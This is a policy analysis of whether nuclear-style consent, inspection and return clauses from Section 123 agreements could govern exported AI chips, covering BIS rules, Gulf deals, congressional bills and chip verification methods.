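General Prohibition 10 extends the duties to people who never saw the licence. Nobody may buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service a controlled item if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If a dealer smuggles accelerators into a data centre, an operator who knows they were smuggled breaks the law by running them, and a repair company that knows it breaks the law by replacing a failed part. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate the prohibition, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of US rules.

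An individual who wilfully violates the Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Foreign companies are often beyond the reach of American courts, so cutting them off from American goods is usually the more practical threat. BIS can do this with a denial order or by adding them to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for items they could otherwise buy freely.

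### What changes when the duties fall on companies

If a Saudi data centre operator sold its chips without permission, BIS could punish the operator. If the Saudi government seized the same chips for its armed forces, the United States could protest and stop further sales, but it could not say that the government had broken a promise unless it had obtained one separately. Under a Section 123 agreement, military use of an American reactor would break the government's own commitment.

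Domestic law has some advantages for the exporting country. BIS can tighten its rules without negotiating and apply the new rules to chips already abroad. The United States cannot easily do this with nuclear exports, which carry the obligations in force at the time of transfer.

BIS can relax the rules just as quickly. It published the diffusion rule in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, before companies had to comply with most of it. No agreement protects a buyer's government from a sudden change in American policy, so it has less reason to help enforce that policy. It may even forbid its companies to comply. China gave itself the power to do so in 2021, through rules against foreign laws it considers unjustified.

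The United States puts pressure on governments as well as companies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. These threats might persuade a government to act against smugglers, but they give American officials no agreed rights in its territory.

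### End-use checks

BIS can inspect a foreign buyer before approving a licence, or visit after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. A licence may require the buyer to admit inspectors, but the visit also depends on the host government. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding between the two governments.

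In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy for cases in which a government prevents a check:

1. If the government has still not allowed the check 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. A listed company cannot receive goods under exceptions to the licensing rules.
2. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

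The company therefore bears the penalty for something its government did. The penalty may give the company a reason to lobby for the visit, but it will not help much if the government considers foreign inspections a threat to its sovereignty.

Like these checks, the US nuclear site visits that GAO audited needed the host's permission. The IAEA also inspects nuclear sites, under an agreement that the host government has signed, but no international body inspects AI chips.

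### The approved data centre programme

One chip export programme has required an assurance from the host government. BIS already had a system of "validated end-users", foreign companies that it vets once so that American exporters can ship certain goods to them without individual licences. In October 2024 it extended this system to data centres. Applicants had to describe their customers and security arrangements and accept on-site reviews by US officials. The host country also had to assure the United States that technology received under the programme would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

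Under this arrangement, as with advance consent to reprocessing, the United States examines a whole programme and then stops reviewing each shipment. But an assurance about one data centre is much narrower than a Section 123 agreement, which covers all trade of a given kind for decades and goes before Congress.

The programme's current status is less clear. The diffusion rule reorganised it three months after it began, and BIS has since rescinded that rule.

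### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could often rent them in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them from China over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

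The November rule narrows this gap but does not treat remote access itself as an export. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

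A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

For the faster B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the threshold is about 330. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt.

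The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Indonesia starts with local customers and later rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it did not buy the chips directly from the exporter. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so companies may well dispute them.

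US chip rules treat ownership more strictly than nuclear agreements do. If a foreign investor buys a company that holds American nuclear material, the purchase may not count as a transfer that needs US approval. Under the November rule, the restrictions cover a data centre's customer once it has a Chinese parent company, even if its name and staff stay the same. BIS has been less consistent about ownership in its Entity List. A 2025 rule would extend the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

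Remote access licensing is the chip rule closest to alteration consent, because it can restrict what a buyer does with chips that never move. The main difference is that the new licence requirement depends on the customer's nationality, while alteration consent depends on the activity. A Saudi company can train a very large model for itself without asking the United States again, unless its licence or older controls, such as those on weapons of mass destruction, restrict the work.

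The same rule made Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil subject to licensing because BIS saw a high risk of diversion there. American-owned companies in those countries remain exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

### How far governments have made promises

The diffusion rule would have given governments a strong reason to negotiate. For most countries, it capped total exports to buyers without special approval at about 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security. The policy ended before this incentive could have much effect.

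#### The Gulf approvals

The Trump administration has preferred individual deals. When the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025, the White House said that the UAE had committed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology. This government promise addresses much the same risk as retransfer consent, but it leaves the UAE to decide on individual transfers under its own law. It does not give the United States a veto beyond the one it already claims under the Export Administration Regulations.

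On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them in detail.

The published conditions apply to the companies, G42 and Humain. Their governments have considerable influence over them, so the companies' promises may carry some of the weight of official ones, but they are legally weaker. A change in government policy could prevent a company from keeping its promises, and the United States might then have a claim only against the company.

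Outsiders also know much less about these terms than about nuclear ones. Anyone can read most Section 123 agreements and check whether they contain a right of return. But US law generally keeps export licences confidential, so outside experts cannot tell whether the Gulf approvals contain strict inspection rights or little more than a duty to file reports.

#### The draft rule of March 2026

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft Commerce Department rule that would have called for security assurances from the host government if a project involved more than 200,000 chips. The department withdrew the draft the same month.

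The threshold would have limited the draft's importance. The two Gulf approvals total 70,000 chips, so neither would have come close to the threshold. Still, the draft suggests that officials thought company promises were not enough for the largest data centres, which is similar to the reasoning behind Section 123.

#### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a separate programme to promote exports, the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. Selected packages can receive diplomatic support and help from federal lending agencies.

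The order requires the companies to comply with export controls and policies on end users. It does not require the buyer's government to accept terms on resale, inspection or return. The programme currently offers benefits mainly to sellers, but because buyers value cheap finance, it could give the United States leverage if it later wanted such terms.

### The conditions on sales to China

The most detailed public conditions apply to China, whose government has made no commitments in return. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 15 January, allows case-by-case review of exports that BIS previously presumed it would refuse. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, with a TPP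 of about 36,000, does not.

The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must also certify several things, listed in the Federal Register (2026):

- The United States has enough of the product.
- Making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better products for American users.
- The recipient has shown that it has sufficient security procedures.
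- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance.

Total sales of a chip to China also cannot exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

Most of these conditions protect American supply or confirm that the exporter is shipping the right chip, and BIS can check them before export. The main condition on the buyer's conduct covers security procedures, and it still depends on the exporter's certification. In a nuclear agreement, by contrast, the most important promises concern the years after delivery.

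### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The first, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters use a "chip security mechanism" to detect diversion. The committee text of March 2026 lists several possible mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and impose a requirement within a year of enactment, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that companies could instead attest to where their chips are, or the chips could signal their own location.

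Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived. Nuclear practice supports her objection, since the Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit with a day's notice or less. The Commerce Department could fix this by providing for unannounced audits in its regulations, because "periodic" does not rule them out.

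In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this or put anything in writing, but the company is a member of the association, so Foster's account, if accurate, weakens the objection.

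The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none (Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million of federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That is less per year than the $4 million it costs to run the American nuclear materials database, but the estimate excludes what chipmakers would spend.

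The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier House version would also have let Congress review and block individual chip licences, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. In July, the Office of Senator Banks posted a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that all three would go into the Senate's defence bill.

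Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), that this was the last approval the bills needed to be included in the defense bill. Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, so none of the three bills was law on 5 December.

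Two other bills have each passed one chamber. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The November rule does not depend on that authority, because it attaches the licence requirement to the chips. In May the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

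All these bills would change US law and companies' duties, but even the Chip Security Act would not require a foreign government to let auditors in.

### How the chip rules compare with the nuclear rights

The table gives the nearest chip rule in December 2026 for each of the main nuclear rights.

| Nuclear right or condition | Nearest chip rule | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retransfer consent | Licences for re-exports and transfers within a country | Binds companies, and many destinations need no licence |
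| Conditions on plants copied from US technology | Foreign direct product rule | Applies without the other government's agreement |
| Conditions on plutonium made with US exports | **None** | The diffusion rule's control on model weights no longer exists |
| Alteration consent | Licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries | Depends on who the customer is, not on what it does |
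| Advance consent | Approved data centre programme | Covers individual data centres, and its current status is unclear |
| No military or explosive use | Controls on weapons-related and some military uses | No general promise of peaceful use by the host government |
| Adequate physical security | Security conditions in some licences | Usually confidential, and they bind the company |
| Safeguards for as long as the partner has the items | End-use checks and company reports | No permanent inspection system or international inspectorate |
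| Fallback safeguards | **None** | No inspectorate exists for a fallback to replace |
| Right of return | **None** | BIS can stop further sales and prohibit the use of diverted chips, but has no general right to demand chips back |
| End of exports after serious misconduct | Entity List, denial orders and new licence requirements | Mostly at the government's discretion |

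## Could consent rights govern exported AI chips?

Writers on AI policy have borrowed much from nuclear history, mostly from the NPT and the IAEA. None of the main proposals copies the clauses of Section 123, and there appears to be no published draft of a "123 agreement" for chips.

### What others have proposed

The closest proposal in the academic literature is the "Secure Chips Agreement" in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that failed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. They would start with a registry that gives each chip its own identity, and later add random audits and security features in the hardware.

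In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member states commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. He says the proposal takes only "loose inspiration" from the NPT and the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, ban some research and track AI chips to verify compliance.

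All three would create common rules for a group of states, whereas a Section 123 agreement gives one supplier a veto over certain things a buyer might do with certain goods. Two American arrangements are closer to a Section 123 agreement, although neither uses nuclear language.

In 2024, Microsoft made a deal with G42, the Emirati AI company. The deal's security terms are in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes as a contract between the two companies, despite the name. The US and Emirati governments helped negotiate it. The contract provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, but it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres.

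The other is the draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the draft called for government-to-government assurances from firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips, in addition to its conditions for projects of 200,000 or more. A purchase as large as G42's or Humain's would therefore have needed such assurances. According to the draft, Saudi Arabia had already been required to give them. If so, the United States has a Saudi government promise about chips, but nobody outside the two governments can check whether it includes a right of consent.

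### A retransfer clause for chips

With as few changes as possible, the nuclear clause would read:

> Accelerators supplied under this agreement will not be transferred to unauthorised persons, or beyond the partner's jurisdiction or control, without the consent of the United States.

Suppose a company in the partner country buys 35,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. It resells 5,000 of them and rents another 10,000 to a foreign firm, which uses them over the internet. The company trains a model on the remaining 20,000 for three months, then sends a copy of the model to a customer abroad.

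The clause clearly covers the resale. If the buyer is abroad, the chips leave the partner's jurisdiction, and if the buyer is a local company that neither government has authorised, it counts as an unauthorised person. Chips are also easier to follow than uranium in one respect, because nobody melts them down and mixes them with chips from elsewhere. The conditions can therefore stay with each chip instead of applying to a quantity in an account. Belfield thinks a basic registry would need reports from only six companies.

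The rental is harder to classify. The chips stay in the same building, under the same owner and the same country's laws, so in the ordinary sense nobody has transferred them. The United States could argue that the foreign firm is an unauthorised person and now has everything that makes the chips valuable. But the partner country would still control the chips, since it could order the data centre to cut the customer off. Even BIS's November 2026 rule restricts rentals by licensing the chips, not by treating remote use as an export. A negotiator who wanted to cover rentals would be unwise to rely on the word "transferred".

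An AI model trained on the chips is a file of numbers, and the consent clause does not cover it unless the agreement defines it as a product of the chips. Without that definition, the company can send the model anywhere. The nuclear clause covers plutonium because it expressly includes special nuclear material produced with the supplied items.

Two additions would close both gaps:

> Giving a foreign person the use of more than an agreed amount of computing power on supplied accelerators counts as a transfer. The same conditions apply to the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on supplied accelerators, and to copies and modified versions of those weights.

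For the amount of computing power, the negotiators could borrow the 12 million TPP in the November rule. The 10,000 rented chips have a combined TPP of 360 million, or 30 times as much. Whether the model is covered depends on how long the company trained it. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, three months (7.8 million seconds) on 20,000 chips comes to

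20,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations,

so the company would need consent to send the model abroad. After one month it would have used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and would not.

| What the company does | Nuclear wording | With the additions | US export rules in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resells 5,000 chips | Needs consent | Needs consent | Licence needed for many destinations |
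| Rents 10,000 chips to a foreign firm | Unclear | Needs consent | Licence needed if the firm or its ultimate parent is based in China or certain other countries |
| Sends the trained model abroad | Not covered | Needs consent above 10²⁶ operations | No control on model weights as such |

### When is a model a product of the chips?

The United States has already written a version of the second addition into a rule. The diffusion rule's control on model weights, which extended to some models trained abroad, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. BIS never enforced the control, so whether its definition would have worked is unknown.

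An agreement's definition would have to deal with models trained only partly on supplied chips. If two-thirds of the fuel in a reactor is American, the United States can claim two-thirds of the plutonium, but it cannot usefully claim two-thirds of a model. The wording above avoids this problem by counting only the operations performed on supplied chips. A company could keep its training on those chips just below the threshold, but it would then have to do the rest on other chips.

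Later generations of a model are harder to cover. Nuclear agreements can cover plutonium through any number of cycles, and it makes sense to treat modified copies of a model the same way. But a company can also train a new model on an old one's answers, a method called distillation that takes a fraction of the computing power. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that many people believe the Chinese company DeepSeek learned from an OpenAI model, perhaps in this way. If the clause covered distilled models, it could apply to a model that had never run on an American chip and whose developer had never signed anything. If it didn't, a customer abroad could get much of the original model's ability without receiving the weights. The clause should probably exclude distilled models, because a claim over every model trained on another's answers would be almost impossible to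 enforce.

The diffusion rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. If a consent clause had the same exemption, a company could avoid asking permission to send a model to one customer by releasing the weights to everyone. An agreement could require consent before publication, but many governments and researchers would object to an American veto over what they publish. A consent clause could more easily leave out remote use of a model. The diffusion rule added no restrictions on remote use, because the weights stay where they are and the operator can refuse a customer.

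### What would alteration consent cover?

If applied literally to chips, the nuclear clause on changes "in form or content" would require US consent for the wrong activities. Replacing a chip's firmware would arguably need consent, which might be useful if the firmware reported the chip's location. But a company could train any model without consent, because training does not alter a chip the way a reactor alters its fuel.

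The drafters would therefore have to name the acts that need consent. Enrichment is a good choice in nuclear agreements because few countries do it, it normally needs a dedicated plant, and it accounts for most of the effort of making bomb material. The table compares enrichment with three things a buyer might do with AI chips.

| Act | Is it rare? | Is it visible? | Is it close to the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
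| Enriching uranium | Yes | Fairly, though secret plants are possible | Yes |
| Training a model above a compute threshold | Only if the threshold keeps up with the largest models | The data centre is visible, but the purpose of its work is not | Partly, since most large models have ordinary uses |
| Joining chips into a larger cluster | Yes, for the largest clusters | Yes, if the chips are in one place | Less, because a cluster is only the means |
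| Removing a model's safeguards | No | No | Yes |

#### A large training run

Belfield finds the analogy between training and enrichment "highly suggestive", because both depend on a scarce input that governments could regulate. In 2024 he expected that only a few companies would be able to carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. That no longer describes runs at 10²⁶ operations well. Together, the 35,000 chips in the example could complete one in about 37 days at the same 40 percent efficiency.

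A higher threshold would make covered runs rare again, but it would miss dangerous work that needs less computing power. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment judged that tens of thousands of chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. It also thought restricting chips at that scale was unlikely to be practical because so many people could rent computing power remotely.

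#### A larger cluster

Requiring consent for clusters would be more like regulating enrichment plants than regulating enrichment itself. This is practical because officials can see a building, its power supply and its chips before anyone trains a model there. Cluster size also limits how quickly a partner can train. A cluster of 35,000 B200s would need about a year for a run of 10²⁷ operations, so a partner that wanted to finish in a month would first have to ask for a much larger cluster.

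American officials have considered something similar. Under the March 2026 draft, installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that stopped the chips from joining a cluster. Belfield suggests using hardware to limit the speed of connections between chips, so that buyers could not use the chips for the largest training runs.

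The weakness of a cluster-based rule is that a company can connect several data centres. An agreement could count linked sites together, as the November 2026 rule does, but a link is much harder to see than a building. If developers learn to train the largest models efficiently across many small sites, a cluster-based rule would lose most of its value.

#### Removing safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. Removing these refusals is a much more direct step towards harm than connecting more chips. But anyone who holds a model's weights can remove them by retraining the model, which takes relatively little computing power, gives no outward sign and can be done on chips that no agreement covers. A government could promise to forbid this, just as a nuclear partner promises not to make explosives. A right of consent would add little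 to that promise, because nobody planning to retrain a model secretly would ask for consent.

The size of a cluster is therefore the most workable trigger for consent, even though training is the better analogy. A partner could also notify the United States of very large training runs without waiting for approval. These notices would at least show whether owners were using their clusters as they had said they would.

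### Advance consent for trusted operators

Data centres change customers far more often than reactors change fuel, so requiring consent for each large rental would be slow. It would also give American officials insight into every operator's business. The likely solution is advance consent, much like the approval BIS offered data centres under its 2024 programme.

The diffusion rule contained a more interesting version. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could have received the best chips in those countries without a licence if they signed a one-time certificate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, signing meant promising to get the bureau's approval before renting outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. Outsiders were firms located or based outside those countries, or with a parent company outside them. This combined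 the two nuclear consent rights, since operators could use their own chips freely and serve ordinary customers, but needed approval before letting certain foreign firms train models above the threshold.

An agreement could use the same approach. For the buyer in the example, the United States might approve a cluster of 35,000 chips at a named site and all rentals below the threshold. It could also ask for a list of certain customers. According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 rule on sales to China already requires applicants to list remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including Russia and Iran.

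The need for a government promise would depend partly on who runs the data centre. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that the US government's export packages include cloud services operated by American companies. If Amazon runs the chips in Saudi Arabia, as it plans to in its project with Humain, US law applies directly to the operator. In a separate project with Nvidia, Humain will run the chips itself, so that project needs a government promise more. Chavez found no published security agreement for either project in October 2025.

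Advance consent would be less risky for chips than for plutonium in one way, because chips go out of date within a few years. Japan's approval lasted for 30 years, but an approval for chips could cover one generation and expire before the next. The buyer would then have a strong reason to keep its promises, because it would soon want new chips. Stockpiling would not help it much, since old chips, unlike the reactor fuel that India wanted to store, would be a poor substitute for new ones. This incentive would not protect models, however, because a model that the company had already sent abroad would still exist after the approval ended.

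### Objections to the comparison

#### Most uses are harmless, and companies own the chips

O'Keefe concedes that the comparison with highly enriched uranium is imperfect, because AI has a much wider range of beneficial uses. Low-enriched reactor fuel may be a fairer comparison. Almost all of it is used to generate electricity, yet the United States still requires consent before a partner transfers or reprocesses it. A consent requirement for chips could also apply to only a small share of them. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

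This reply works well for resale, where officials need to know only who is getting the chips. It is less convincing for alteration consent. Reprocessing fuel is a known industrial process, but a request to train a model may give officials little information about what the model will be able to do. The November rule had to exempt recommender systems because their customers' nationality and computing power did not distinguish social media feeds from more worrying work. A consent system based on activities would need many more such exemptions.

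Private ownership is a weaker objection. Private companies such as TEPCO and Cameco also own nuclear material, and their governments apply the agreements to them through licences. Many governments have no such licences for data centres, so they would have to pass laws before they could apply a chip agreement to private operators. In the Gulf, the distinction between company and government is not very sharp. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain and the crown prince chairs the company, so a promise from the Saudi government would bind the people who make Humain's decisions.

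#### Models are easy to copy, and thresholds age

In the diffusion rule, BIS warned that anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Plutonium accounting works because the same kilogram cannot be in two places, but copying a model leaves the original in the data centre, so nothing is missing. A retransfer clause for models would still influence companies that want American chips next year and have a reputation to protect. It would do very little against a thief or a government acting in secret, so policy should rely mainly on control over the chips.

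Thresholds present a different problem. Egan reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by half about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as much two years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations.

A threshold intended to catch a particular danger would therefore have to fall. But Belfield explains that governments usually want their thresholds to rise, so that they affect only the few largest models. An agreement with a single threshold could serve only one of these aims. Uranium does not have this problem, because enriching natural uranium to 90 percent takes the same amount of separative work as it did in 1978.

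The usual answer is to make the threshold adjustable, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists an adjustable threshold among that rule's features. BIS can change its own rule at any time, but a partner government would be unlikely to sign an agreement that let Washington change the main condition alone. The two governments could put the threshold in an annex and review it every year. If they failed to agree on a new one, the old one would remain, and the clause would gradually stop covering what it was written for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that advances in AI or in the way companies develop it would make its limits less effective.

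#### No treaty supports the conditions

A nuclear partner that the United States asks for a veto over reprocessing has usually already promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty prohibits states from building particular AI systems. A government that refuses an American veto over its data centres has therefore broken no promise, and we can infer little about its intentions from its refusal.

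The history of Section 123 shows that bilateral conditions can come before a treaty. The earliest buyers accepted American inspectors before the IAEA or the NPT existed, because they wanted the reactors. But those buyers could see that the conditions were meant to prevent nuclear weapons. The March 2026 draft would have let the United States ask for investment in American data centres as well as security guarantees. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Alper and Nellis that the draft's breadth raised concerns that the government wanted negotiating leverage over allies more than security. A right of consent would be much harder to defend if buyers expected to have to make an unrelated concession for each approval.

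Belfield also expects complaints that the arrangement is hierarchical, as with the NPT, and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent the limits. O'Keefe would offer members a share of AI's benefits in return, but warns that a state could take the chips and models and then leave the agreement. Remote computing access would be safer to offer than hardware, since the supplier can withdraw it.

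#### Buyers could turn to China

China does not yet make enough AI chips to supply buyers who dislike American terms. CNAS (2026) calculated in January that the new rule on sales to China would allow China to buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year, which puts expected Chinese production below 450,000. The UAE alone could reportedly import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year under its preliminary deal with the United States, according to Chavez. That equals about 1.1 million H200s by TPP, so China could not have filled an order of that size even by exporting every chip it made.

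The quality of Chinese chips is a further obstacle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. It also says the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent.

The objection is stronger for smaller buyers and for later years. A ministry that needs 2,000 chips to run existing models could manage with slower chips, and China could supply that many for diplomatic reasons. China is also spending close to $100 billion on its chip industry through a state fund, Egan reports, and even some close American allies have called for computing power that does not depend on the United States. Conditions can also reduce sales. Reuters reported in March 2026 that American security requirements had held up the permitted shipments to China and might persuade China not to buy the chips.

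The United States could respond by asking for less from small buyers. A right of consent over resale barely burdens an honest buyer, so it could apply to every large shipment. A right of consent over clusters is much more intrusive, and would be easiest to obtain from the few buyers who want more chips than any other supplier can sell them.

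## Could inspection and return clauses govern exported AI chips?

If nobody checked, a government could easily break a promise not to resell chips or enlarge a cluster without American consent. Nuclear agreements leave most of the checking to the IAEA, with fallback safeguards in case the agency stops inspecting. An agreement on AI chips could not copy this arrangement yet, because no equivalent agency inspects them.

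### Who would inspect

No international body appears to inspect AI chips or data centres today, although several writers have proposed it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that AI arms control will fail unless governments can check that commitments are kept, and that Australia could provide the checks. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing the most advanced AI can be independently audited.

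An agreement signed now would therefore have to make American inspection the main system, as the first Section 123 agreements did before the IAEA existed. The drafters could still allow for an international inspectorate by borrowing from the 1972 agreement with South Korea, which suspended American inspection rights for as long as the United States accepted IAEA safeguards as a substitute. A chip version might read:

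> United States personnel may inspect supplied accelerators at listed sites on 24 hours' notice. This right does not apply while both governments agree that an international body is carrying out equivalent inspections. It applies again if either government withdraws its agreement.

The drafters would also need a substitute for American inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources, so the agency might not have the staff for regular visits. The agreement could name a third-country auditor acceptable to both governments.

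Some hosts would resist American inspectors. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in China, says that under the draft rule the Commerce Department withdrew in March, US officials might have entered foreign data centres to examine servers and operating logs. It describes this as a challenge to the host's judicial sovereignty and data security. Operators might also have been denied chips if they withheld customer information, or lost customers if they disclosed it. Limiting inspection to listed sites, as the Saudi safeguards agreement does, would help with the objection to inspectors' access but not with the operators' disclosure problem.

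### What an inspector could check

| Check | What it can show | How ready it is | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Whether the declared chips are on site | Ready now | Visits are expensive and need the host's cooperation |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible, and early tools are in use | They do not show who is using the chip |
| Power use | Whether a site's consumption fits its declared number of chips | Electricity meters are ordinary equipment | It says little about the purpose of the work |
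| Workload records | Who the customers are and how much computing power each one uses | Operators can keep logs, but tools to confirm them independently are not ready | The records contain commercial secrets |

#### Counting chips

Inspectors need a list of exported chips to check their counts against. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled chips, which would provide much of that list.

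With a good list, inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre has declared 35,000 B200s and 330 are missing, which is about the number that the November 2026 rule treats as a significant volume of computing power. If an inspector picks *n* chips at random from the list and asks to see each one, the chance of discovering that something is wrong is about

1 − (1 − 330 ÷ 35,000)ⁿ.

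Checking 320 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 33 were missing, the inspector would need to check roughly 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting large diversions but poorly for small ones. Finding a single chip missing would not prove that hundreds were gone, but it would justify a full count.

Inspectors also need to know that each chip they check is the one on the list. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel tested a way to recognise individual chips by a hardware "fingerprint" instead of a stored digital key. The method re-identified up to 100 percent of the chips, but only in small-scale tests, so it is still a proof of concept.

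#### Locating them from a distance

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video, inventory software and geolocation. One of its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the results in October 2026 in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

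CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could introduce in about a year, chosen for feasibility and cost-effectiveness.

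Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

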